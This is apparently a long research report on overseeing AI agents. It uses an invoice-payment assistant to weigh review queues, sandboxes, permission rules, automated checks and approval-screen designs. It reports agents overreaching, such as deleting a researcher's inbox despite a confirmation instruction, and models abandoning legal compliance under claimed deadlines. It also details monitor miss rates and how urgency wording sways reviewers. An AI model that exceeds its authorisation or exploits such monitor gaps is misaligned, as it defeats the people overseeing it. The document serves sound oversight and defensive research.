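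The evidence that repetition dulls people's responses comes mostly from hospital alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, but they found no such decline in their own data. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients' condition, links frequent false alerts to staff ignoring alarms and sometimes disabling them. Phishing research partly conflicts with this evidence, since repeated cues may have strengthened the habit of clicking in the university campaigns that Hydari and colleagues analysed.

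Both ideas could be right at different frequencies. In the earlier example of an auditor's log sample, records supported 51 of the 60 requests marked urgent. If the assistant also marked another 140 requests urgent when they had no deadline, records would support only 51 of 200, and a sensible clerk would discount the label. Hospitals have tried to keep their strongest alerts rare by ranking alerts by severity, but according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, the evidence that this is feasible comes from single-site studies.

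Dulling might even help against manufactured urgency, because a clerk who no longer reacts to "urgent" is harder to rush. But payments with real deadlines would then wait in the queue with everything else.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying how many requests carry the label and comparing reviewers' decisions late in a session. If the label restores attention, reviewers should deny a larger share of unsafe requests when they are labelled, without denying many more safe ones. If overuse weakens the label's effect, that advantage should shrink as the label becomes more common. If the label only makes reviewers hurry, they should decide faster on labelled requests, and both approve more unsafe ones and deny more safe ones.

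## Deciding which requests need a person

If reviewers catch fewer dangerous requests when they have too many to read, a company has to choose which requests they see. It can choose based on whether it could undo the proposed action and how much harm the action would do if it were wrong. Fixed rules and sandboxes can then handle the routine requests, and a person can review the rest.

A request's claim to be urgent should not affect whether a person reviews it. If the supplier's bank details are false, the company loses $48,000 whether the clerk pays at 4:20 pm today or on Friday. If "urgent" requests could skip review, anyone could also avoid it by typing the word. A real deadline can move a request up the clerk's queue, but the clerk should still review it.

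If a thief has a company card number, waiting for a manager to get out of a meeting gives the thief time to use it. The AI can freeze the card without a person's approval because a freeze is easy to lift. For actions that are both irreversible and truly urgent, the company needs a reviewer on call.

### Sorting by harm and reversibility

Anthropic graded the harm in real coding sessions on a scale that combines both facts. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous, or outside the task's ordinary scope. Operators should decide explicitly how to oversee transfers, deletions, passwords, permission changes, and outside messages, though these don't all need the same treatment.

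Some commercial agents already use tiers of safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a user's behalf. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

The categories should describe what an action does, because people disagree about what counts as risky. Reviewers who labelled Turan's 125 coding-agent actions agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, three people labelled 120 software tools by whether the tools handled sensitive data and whether they affected anyone besides the user, and their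 kappa was 0.89. The two studies used different material, but "does this send money outside the company?" is easier to answer consistently than "is this risky?"

A company should also decide in advance which categories of request need a person, because the time available partly determined how closely the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues watched their agents.

### What rules and sandboxes can settle

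Anthropic's *permission modes*, in the Claude Code documentation, describes a fixed order for these decisions. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, block it or require the user's approval. With a few exceptions, it then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project. Everything else goes to an automated reviewer.

Rules that allow actions have to be narrow. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Claude Code now ignores those broad rules when the automated reviewer is on. For the invoice assistant, "pay approved suppliers" would be too broad. A better rule would name the supplier and account and set a monthly limit.

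The software also has to enforce the rules itself. The user-rules study mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to. Anthropic warns that Claude Code can lose track of a limit the user stated in conversation when it condenses the conversation to save space. Condensing the conversation doesn't affect a rule in the settings.

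*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to allow it. A sandbox is an isolated environment where a command can't affect anything outside. Caper records which files the command changed, which passwords or keys it read and where it tried to connect, and an automated reviewer compares that record with what the user asked for. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the sandbox to its earlier state.

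This helps because a command's text may not reveal what it does. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file it reads. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool. They paired each with a safe task that had the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the safe tasks.

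Restoring a sandbox can't bring back money or an email that has gone out, so Caper blocks outside connections during the trial run. Sandboxes therefore work well for files and code, but they don't help with the supplier payment.

Companies should be careful about letting a model do the sorting. In a technical test for the user-rules study, a model assigned tools to categories based on their descriptions. When the researcher simulated rules that each blocked one category, the model's mistakes let through 14% of the tools the rules should have stopped. A company whose assistant uses only a few dozen tools could have a person label each one.

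### Five requests, sorted

Suppose the invoice assistant makes these five requests in one afternoon:

| Request | Urgency wording | Can the company undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up last quarter's invoices by supplier | "URGENT, the board meets in ten minutes" | It changes nothing | A wrong total, which someone can correct | Run it and log it |
| Delete duplicate invoice copies from a folder | None | Yes, from a saved copy of the folder | Some files go missing for a few hours | Run it in a sandbox and keep the saved copy |
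| Pay the $310 monthly phone bill | "Final notice" | Not easily | $310 | A fixed rule pays it if the account is on file and the amount is under $500; otherwise a person decides |
| Release $48,000 to a supplier | "Before 5 pm, the CFO is waiting" | Probably not | $48,000 | A person decides |
| Raise the assistant's own payment limit | "Needed tonight to clear the backlog" | Yes, but not the payments made in the meantime | Anything up to the new limit | A fixed rule blocks it |

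The most urgently worded request here is also the least harmful. Some payments, such as the phone bill, can go ahead without a person, but the rule should also cap the daily total so that small mistakes can't add up to a large one. The fifth request would make irreversible actions possible by raising the limit, even though an administrator could lower it again. Only an administrator working outside the assistant should be able to change that limit.

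If 54 of the clerk's 60 daily requests were like the other four, only six would need a person. At ten minutes each, those six would take an hour, while checking all 60 would take ten hours. But a request the software had sorted wrongly could go unnoticed, so someone should check a sample of the 54 afterwards.

### Who should make the decision?

The user-rules study, run in August 2026, compared three ways of dividing decisions between people and software. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the tasks.

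One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
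|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an excessive action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action. It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automated review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

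The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. For private information, "never" would have blocked every excessive action and no necessary ones, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

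The automated review group is just as interesting. The model had referred every excessive action, so its sorting missed nothing, and seven of each participant's ten prompts deserved a denial. People still approved 46% of those seven. Better sorting can't do much for a checkpoint whose reviewers approve nearly half of what they should refuse. (The study says little about fatigue, since 18 prompts in a couple of minutes probably won't wear anyone out.)

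People who reviewed every action denied 59.6% of the excessive actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones. Their d′ of about 1.8 means they could tell the two kinds apart fairly well, and their c of about 0.7 means they leaned towards approval. This suggests a company could gain more from firmer rules about what to refuse than from training people to spot overreach.

An action outside the task isn't always harmful. Of the 34 people asked to approve every action, 30 allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of the excessive actions rather than 40%. No real money or data was at stake. The researcher also recruited some of the rule-writers later and didn't assign them at random, although the result was similar among the people who were randomly assigned.

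A company that writes its own rules should use "ask" only where the answer depends on the case. The study suggests building narrower rules from repeated decisions. For example, after reviewers approve several messages to the same recipient, the software could offer a rule that allows messages to that recipient only.

A model could also learn a person's preferences from past decisions, but it might copy their mistakes. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues used the choices of 205 people to build a system that predicts whether someone would share a piece of personal data. Its predictions matched people's choices 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time for high-confidence predictions, but participants often allowed too much or too little. A system that learned from a clerk who approves nearly everything would probably do the same.

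### Approving a plan instead of each step

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to have a person approve the agent's plan before it starts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people supervising agents that operate websites as a person would. The four oversight strategies it compared on live websites differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved.

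Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies didn't improve people's success at stopping a problematic action as much once it was visible. People's decisions to step in depended partly on whether they could tell that a risky moment needed their judgement. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. With 48 people and four strategies, the study could easily have missed modest differences.

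For the clerk, a plan might read "pay this week's eleven approved invoices". A reviewer checking it on Monday morning could spot an invoice that doesn't belong, long before anyone mentions 5 pm, but couldn't catch a wrong account number that the assistant enters on Thursday. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also notes that high-level plans don't show errors in the details of each step. Plan approval could reduce surprises, but large payments would still need their own check.

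### Does an automated reviewer resist a deadline?

The best evidence that a deadline such as "before 5 pm" can affect an AI model comes from Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*. They had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant at an invented company and asked each to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000, and choosing a certified supplier counted as compliance. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

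The researchers varied the wording of the regulation, the size and likelihood of the fine, and what the employee said. In one version, the assistant's instructions mentioned the regulation neutrally, without ordering anyone to follow it, and described a $2,400 fine as unlikely. When the employee also claimed to have a deadline, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model and to zero in ten of them.

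Part of that result is due to some models rarely complying even without a deadline. With the same wording and the same fine but no deadline, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 10%, so adding a deadline could not lower their compliance much. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash provide better evidence. Both complied at least 84% of the time without the deadline, but with it GPT-OSS-120B complied 9% of the time and Qwen 3.5 Flash 0%.

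The researchers then added a strict instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked. Under the deadline, Qwen recovered to 100%, but the next best model, GPT-OSS, reached only 45%, and three models stayed at zero. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so it could be off by about ten percentage points, which is far too little to explain the fall in GPT-OSS or Qwen.

Claims of authority had less effect on some models. When the employee simply insisted on overriding the regulation, GPT-OSS still complied 67% of the time, but Qwen only 12%. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that models treat a blunt override as a challenge but a deadline as an ordinary fact about the job.

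These models were purchasing assistants, not reviewers. Their instructions were to save money and get reasonable delivery times, whereas a reviewer's would be to look for reasons to refuse. The deadline was also relevant to the choice, because certified suppliers took at least seven days to deliver and the others took two or three. Companies can download and run ten of the twelve models themselves, and the study didn't include newer frontier models. The study shows that a company can't assume an automated reviewer will ignore a deadline, but it doesn't establish how often a deadline would sway one.

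Okamoto and colleagues recommend sending rushed requests to human reviewers. That would be safer than letting a susceptible model decide, but the clerk's queue would again depend on how requests are worded. Many rushed requests could be as harmless as the invoice totals for the board. Questioning the model again might be a safeguard that takes less work. When the employee neutrally asked for a double-check, most models usually kept a compliant answer and often corrected a non-compliant one.

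### A reviewer that doesn't read the agent's reasons

Another approach is to keep the pressure from reaching the automated reviewer. Anthropic's automated check in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the action the agent proposes. The software removes the agent's own messages, so that the agent's arguments can't lead to a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because outsiders may have planted instructions there.

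When Anthropic also showed the check the agent's messages and the material the agent had read, the check became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, though the company doesn't say by how much. The check caught the most when it saw only the proposed actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The check first runs a fast filter that blocks anything doubtful, then a slower stage that reconsiders only the blocked actions. When Anthropic published the design in March, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. Adding the slower stage cut that to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions let through rose from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

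Anthropic has since given the check more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on a set of artificial attacks by Apollo Research.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Claude Code's current documentation describes a stricter standard, under which users have to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous and each approval normally covers one action. By that standard, "the CFO is waiting" wouldn't authorise anything, because it leaves out whether the CFO approved sending $48,000 to this account.

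When the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action still doesn't run.

Most blocks don't go straight to a person, which matters because reviewers may approve dangerous actions that the check caught. Suppose the check misses 17% of dangerous actions, and a reviewer sees the rest but approves 46% of them, as people did in the August experiment. About 55% of the dangerous actions would then go ahead, compared with 17% if the blocks had stood. The 17% and 46% come from very different studies, but making every block easy to overrule is still a real danger.

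Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A company could apply this to the supplier payment by requiring approval from both the automated check and the clerk, so that either can block it.

This design would remove deadlines that the assistant invented or copied from a supplier's email, but not those in the user's own messages, which the check needs to read to know what the user wants. The deadline in the experiment by Okamoto and colleagues came from the user. Anthropic hasn't published a test of whether such deadlines affect its check.

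### What is lost with a genuine explanation

Some explanations are true and relevant to the decision. Suppose the supplier has merged with another company and changed banks, and the assistant has found the signed notice in the contract file. An automated reviewer that receives only "pay $48,000" and an unfamiliar account number would probably block the payment. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem when an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, because the check can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

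Wu and colleagues instead let Caper's automated reviewer see the earlier conversation and shortened versions of the agent's tool results, and told it to treat all of this as evidence and never as orders. Caper did well in their tests, so withholding this material isn't the only workable design. But its reviewer also had a record of what each command had done, which no payment system can provide before the money moves.

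For payments, it might be better to replace the assistant's explanation with facts the software looks up itself. Claude Code already does this before commands that could discard unsaved work. The program finds which files have unsaved changes and passes the result to the automated check, so the check doesn't rely on the agent's description. The payment system could likewise supply the account number on file and the signed notice of the merger. The assistant could point to the notice, but the software would have to fetch it from a folder the assistant can't edit.

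## What the approval screen should show

The facts that a payment system looks up for an automated reviewer can also help the clerk. If the screen shows the account on file next to the account in the request, the clerk can spot a mismatch without relying on the assistant's description. The November 2026 experiment by Hossain and colleagues is the best evidence on whether a fuller screen improves decisions.

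### Four versions of one screen

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and had each of them approve or deny 12 actions that an agent proposed. Half the actions broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen and 960 decisions in all.

The barest screen described the action briefly. The next added exact details, such as which file would go to which recipient. The full log also quoted the user's instruction and listed everything the agent had done, in order. The organised screen had the same facts as the log but arranged them around the action's result. In the example where the auditor should get only summary totals, this screen had a sentence just above the buttons saying that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries behind that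 sentence, but they had to work out for themselves that it conflicted with the instruction.

| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median decision time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 1.60 | 0.35 |
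| Organised evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The values of d′ (how well people tell unsafe requests from safe ones) and c (how much suspicion they need before denying) are approximate because they come from the pooled decisions for each screen. Some people are stricter than others, so pooling usually makes d′ look lower than it is for a typical person.

Sensitivity and the threshold both moved in the direction a company would want, but the lower threshold accounted for more of the drop in unsafe approvals. If only the threshold had changed between the first screen and the last, people would have approved about 33% of unsafe requests and 79% of legitimate ones. If only sensitivity had changed, they would have approved about 45% of unsafe requests and 95% of legitimate ones.

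The change in threshold is also more certain than the change in d′. If we treat every decision as independent, the 95% interval is about 0.3 to 0.8 for the fall in c and about zero to 1.1 for the rise in d′. Both intervals should be somewhat wider, because each person made 12 decisions. So the fuller screens clearly made people stricter, and probably better at recognising unsafe requests.

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding facts rather than organising them. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the full log and 29 of 120 with the organised screen. After adjustment for differences between people and between scenarios, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised screen. But the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so organising the facts may have made no difference to unsafe approvals. It seemed to save about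 five seconds per decision.

### What the fuller screen costs

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 requests are unsafe. At the rates in the experiment, replacing the short description with the organised screen would stop about three more unsafe requests and wrongly block about 58 more legitimate ones. The change is worthwhile if an unsafe approval does more than about 19 times as much harm as a wrongful denial. It easily does for a $48,000 payment, but it might not for a $20 purchase.

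Real reviewers would probably be more lenient than these volunteers, because half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe. A clerk who sees one unsafe request a month has much less reason to expect trouble.

Volunteers took about 17 seconds longer per decision with the organised screen than with the short description. That would add less than two minutes a day if rules and sandboxes leave the clerk only six requests, or about 17 minutes if the clerk reviews all 60. Volunteers also rated the two fullest screens much more demanding, at 44 and 43 on a 100-point workload scale, compared with 27 for the short description. A 20-minute session is too short to show whether that extra effort would tire a clerk by late afternoon.

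### Where a summary can go wrong

The organised screen didn't help with every kind of request. When the problem depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest screens. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain. A payment could involve a similar chain if an account number came from an email, went into the supplier's record and then appeared on an invoice. The invoice would match the record only because the number in both came from the email. For a request like this, the screen could list the three steps.

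The sentence about the result also has to be true, and in the experiment the researchers made sure it was. In a separate test without reviewers, their software detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. When part of the activity log was missing, it caught 51 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, down from 69.

Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice a wrong summary. A clerk might well trust a confident sentence from the company's own software more than one from the assistant. The software in the study therefore returned a separate "unknown" result when it lacked the evidence to judge. On a payment screen, "No record found" is safer than an empty field, which could look like a clean result.

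The same test supports quoting the user's instruction. Without the comparison with that instruction, the software caught only 30 of the 80 multi-step violations, and false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120. General signs of danger were a poor substitute for the user's own prohibitions. The test covered only software, but a clerk who doesn't know the instruction would presumably have the same trouble.

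### When people look but don't find the problem

Reviewers can have plenty of evidence and still lack the evidence they need. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected the output, but they often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. The number of defects they found varied a lot from task to task, while their confidence hardly changed.

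*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem with an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. So a company testing a new approval screen can't judge it by asking clerks whether they like it or feel surer of their decisions.

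The payment clerk could make the same mistake by opening the invoice, checking that the amounts add up and confirming the supplier's name, without comparing the account number with the one on file. It would be better for the software to make that comparison and show the result, because adding more documents to the screen wouldn't prevent the mistake.

Exact details can also be uninformative. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Similarly, a clerk learns little from "account ending 7731" alone. Adding "The company has never paid this account" lets the clerk see why the number matters.

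### Warnings about the assistant

A company might instead warn reviewers that the assistant could be wrong. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested three kinds of warning on 303 people. Each person did three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or planning travel, with an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly compromised. Some saw a single notice at the start, some saw a small reminder with every reply, and some were interrupted by an alert they had to acknowledge when the assistant produced something suspicious.

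Even with the interrupting alert, people reported noticing something unusual in only 25.0% of cases, compared with 20.0% with the constant reminder and 8.6% with the single notice. These figures include people who answered "unsure".

Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people in their methods, but report results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. The percentages match the second set if they are shares of tasks rather than of people (47 of 549, 36 of 180 and 45 of 180). That would also explain how 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, could have noticed something at least once when none of the three rates is above 25%.

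On those numbers, the gap between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance. The gap between the single notice and the other two is harder to explain by chance, but the unequal group sizes leave some doubt about whether the groups were comparable.

Technical professionals did slightly worse than everyone else with each type of warning:

| Warning | Technical professionals | Everyone else |
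|---|---|---|
| Single notice | 6.8% (69 people) | 9.6% (114 people) |
| Constant reminder | 18.4% (29 people) | 21.5% (31 people) |
| Interrupting alert | 22.2% (21 people) | 26.5% (39 people) |

Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that specialists concentrate on the quality of the work and assume the assistant is honest. The evidence for a paradox is weak, because technical professionals noticed a problem in about 12% of tasks across all three warnings and the others in about 15%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results do make it unlikely that technical knowledge gave much protection, so a company shouldn't assume that its IT staff need less information on the screen than its finance clerks.

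The alert helped most when the problem was easy to check. The share of people who noticed the problem rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web search results. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for email, where checking took more work. Only about 20 people seem to have done each task with the alert, so the 40% is probably eight people. The pattern still makes sense, because a clerk can check "this isn't the account on file" in seconds, while an alert that only stops the clerk and advises caution leaves all the checking to do.

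Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who missed the problem often said they trusted AI systems more after the study, particularly if they had seen reminders or alerts. Several said the warnings made the system seem well protected. A clerk who sees "AI can make mistakes" on every request may assume that somebody is looking out for them.

Every task in this study contained a problem, so the study can't show how often the warnings would have made people suspicious of honest work. The participants also didn't approve or deny anything, and someone who can't identify a problem might still decide differently after an alert.

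### A warning that changed decisions

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) found this in an experiment where 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot. At ten points, the chatbot steered them with a dark pattern, for example by flattering them or praising one hotel much more warmly than another. A separate AI model read the conversation and, in some groups, displayed a warning when it detected steering. The warning contained the name of the suspected tactic and a prompt to think again, but no advice on what to choose.

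People who got no help followed the steered advice 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for people who got a warning they could dismiss. That is a difference of 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 28. In one choice, half of the people without help picked a hotel that was rated lower and cost more than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who got the warning.

Another group had to type a reply to the warning before they could continue. Prompts like this are meant to make people reflect, and they have worked in some earlier studies of one-off decisions with AI advice. This group followed the steered advice 63.0% of the time, which did not differ reliably from either the group without help or the group with the plain warning. The experiment gave no sign that forced reflection makes a warning stronger, but with 30 people in each group, it can't establish that forced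 reflection makes one weaker.

A company could easily copy the wrong version, because requiring clerks to type a reason for every approval looks rigorous. The software accepted a reply of any length, so some people may have typed only a word or two to get past the prompt. A specific question, such as which number the clerk called, might work better, but this experiment didn't test one.

Briefing people about the tactics beforehand brought the rate down to about 60%, a difference from the unaided group that could still be chance.

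None of this made people reliably better at recognising the steering. They could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative message, and the plain warning didn't reliably increase flagging. The warning changed what people did without measurably changing what they noticed, so the low rates of noticing that Li and colleagues reported might understate how much an alert would affect approvals.

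In the group that could dismiss warnings, roughly a third of the warnings appeared at points where the researchers had not scripted any steering. Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report whether people became less willing to accept the chatbot's honest suggestions, so the drop from 71.7% to 53.7% could come from better judgement, general reluctance or both. Urgency was not one of the five tactics tested, and participants lost nothing by making a bad choice.

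### What to do with the assistant's argument

The clerk's screen also has to handle the phrase "before 5 pm, the CFO is waiting". Evidence from phone apps suggests that the wording of a request can affect approval by itself. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) varied how Android apps explained their need for a permission, such as camera access, and found that the phrasing significantly affected decisions in a study of 960 people. In one comparison, people were more likely to approve a request that described what wouldn't work without the permission and promised not to collect personal data. They also felt better informed and more in control, although nothing in the request showed whether the promise was true.

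Smith and Jain (2027), in *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason*, found no such effect. In a randomised experiment with 2,579 Android users in the US, neither the presence of a reason nor its content measurably changed whether people shared their location. The type of app and people's demographics mattered. Perhaps most people have already decided which apps should have their location, whereas a clerk has no settled opinion about this payment. That is only a guess, and the experiment is a good reason not to expect too much from rewording.

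Removing the assistant's argument would give the most protection against persuasive wording, but it would hide true and useful explanations, such as the supplier's merger. A reasonable compromise is to move the argument below the facts, label it as the assistant's claim and state whether any record supports it. The position matters because, in several of the experiments on AI advice, people who were short of time stuck with whatever they saw first. Moving the text takes almost no work, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is small.

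### The payment request, before and after

Suppose it is 4:20 pm on Thursday and the clerk's current screen shows this:

> **PRIORITY**
> Release $48,000 to supplier before 5 pm, the CFO is waiting.
> Time remaining: 29:58
> Approve / Deny

The clerk can't see which account would receive the money or why the payment can't wait. The label and the countdown are the most prominent things on the screen, but neither helps the clerk decide.

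A redesigned screen would show the facts first:

| Field | What the clerk sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay $48,000 to the supplier, account ending 7731 | The payment order that will run if the clerk approves |
| Original instruction | "Pay approved invoices when due. Confirm any new bank details first." (Finance manager) | The stored instruction, word for word |
| Result | The money would go to an account the company has never paid. The last 14 payments to this supplier went to the account ending 2046. | Payment history, with a link |
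| Source of the new account | An email that arrived on Monday | The email log, with a link |
| Deadline | The bank's cutoff is 5 pm today. The payment is due on Friday. | The bank's timetable and the contract |
| Cost of waiting until tomorrow | None | The contract |
| Assistant's note, unconfirmed | "Before 5 pm, the CFO is waiting." No record found of a request from the CFO. | The assistant's draft and a search of company records |
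| If nobody answers | The payment stays blocked, and another reviewer gets the request at 4:50 pm | The workflow's settings |

The first row has to describe the payment that will really happen. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for online purchases by AI shopping agents, requires ordinary software, with no language model involved, to run the screen on which the user gives consent. When the user approves a purchase in person, the protocol also ties the approval to the exact final order with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any detail of the order changes. A company could apply both rules to invoices. If the assistant then swapped the account number after the clerk clicked "approve", the codes would no longer match and the payment would fail.

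Ordinary software can fill in most of the other rows as well, using records that the assistant can't edit.

The deadline field gives the supplier's due date as well as the bank's cutoff, because the original line mentions only the cutoff.

The cost of waiting lets the clerk decide how cautious to be. Suppose that the company would lose the whole $48,000 if the request is fraudulent, and that a day's wait would be enough to find out. If waiting costs F when the request is honest, waiting is the better choice whenever the probability of fraud is above

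F / (F + 48,000)

With a late fee of $960, that is about 2%. With a penalty of $20,000, it is about 29%, so the clerk could reasonably approve a payment despite some doubts. In this case waiting costs nothing, so any real doubt is enough to hold the payment. The clerk can't tell which of the three cases applies from "before 5 pm" alone.

The redesigned screen has no countdown, because people solving the alien puzzles relied more on bad advice when they could see a timer. The clerk still needs to know when the request will move to someone else, but a plain time at the bottom of the screen is enough.

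The screen could also show one dismissable alert, "This is not the account on file for this supplier," next to the "approve" button. It should appear only when the records don't match, so that it stays rare enough for the clerk to notice. To find out whether the supplier really changed banks, the clerk has to check outside the screen, which may mean a pause or a second reviewer.

Nobody has tested this screen as a whole, and none of the experiments behind it varied whether a request was urgent. The evidence for its parts is uneven:

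| Element | Tested on people? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact details of the action | Yes | Unsafe approvals were 43.3% with them and 55.0% without, though a gap that size could still be chance |
| Approval tied to the exact order, on a screen without a language model | No | A design rule from AP2 |
| Original instruction | Only together with a full log | Unsafe approvals were 32.5% with both and 43.3% with exact details alone |
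| Sentence about the result | Yes | Unsafe approvals were 24.2% with it and 32.5% with the log, but the interval includes no effect |
| Alert when records disagree | Only in other settings | Inferred from the dismissable warnings in the chatbot experiment and from the easy-to-check tasks in the study by Li and colleagues |
| Deadline with its source and the cost of waiting | No | Inferred from the difference between real deadlines and claims about them |
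| No countdown | Only in another setting | Inferred from the timers in the alien puzzles |
| Assistant's argument set apart | No | Inferred from studies of app permissions, which disagree about whether wording matters |

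## Checking an urgent claim before acting on it

The approval screen can show the clerk that the company has never paid the account ending 7731, but not whether the supplier changed banks. Someone has to ask the supplier, which takes time. The company could put a hold on the payment, a fixed pause before an action can run, and check the request during that time. Holding every payment would make many of them late, so the company needs a way to decide which ones to hold.

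### When a hold is worth its cost

The decision depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the request is bad, H the harm it would do, d the chance that checking catches a bad request, and C the cost of delaying a good one. Holding a bad request prevents d × H of harm on average, and holding a good one costs C. A hold is therefore worthwhile when

p × d × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

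p > C / (C + d × H)

The formula for the $48,000 payment in the previous chapter covered the special case where waiting a day was certain to reveal any fraud, so d was 1.

Suppose a larger payment of $250,000 has come up for approval:

| Harm (H) | Chance the check works (d) | Cost of delay (C) | Hold if the chance of fraud is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 90% | $2,000 | 0.9% |
| $250,000 | 90% | $200,000 | 47% |
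| $250,000 | 10% | $2,000 | 7.4% |

The first two rows show why a false deadline is useful to a fraudster. Someone who convinces the clerk that waiting would cost $200,000 instead of $2,000 raises the threshold from 0.9% to 47% without making the payment look any more honest. The clerk should therefore check the claim about the deadline first. This is often also the quickest check, because finding the due date in a contract takes a minute or two, while confirming a bank account may take a day.

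In the third row, a poor check, such as replying to the email that asked for the money, makes a hold less useful but doesn't make the payment any safer. If the chance of fraud is 5%, approving the payment loses $12,500 on average. The clerk should find a better check or refuse the payment, unless refusing an honest request would cost more than about $13,000.

The formula leaves out the reviewer's time, which the company pays for whether or not the request is genuine. If a phone call costs $10 in wages, that hardly matters for a $250,000 payment. For the $310 phone bill, the call is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is above about 3.6%, even if the delay costs nothing.

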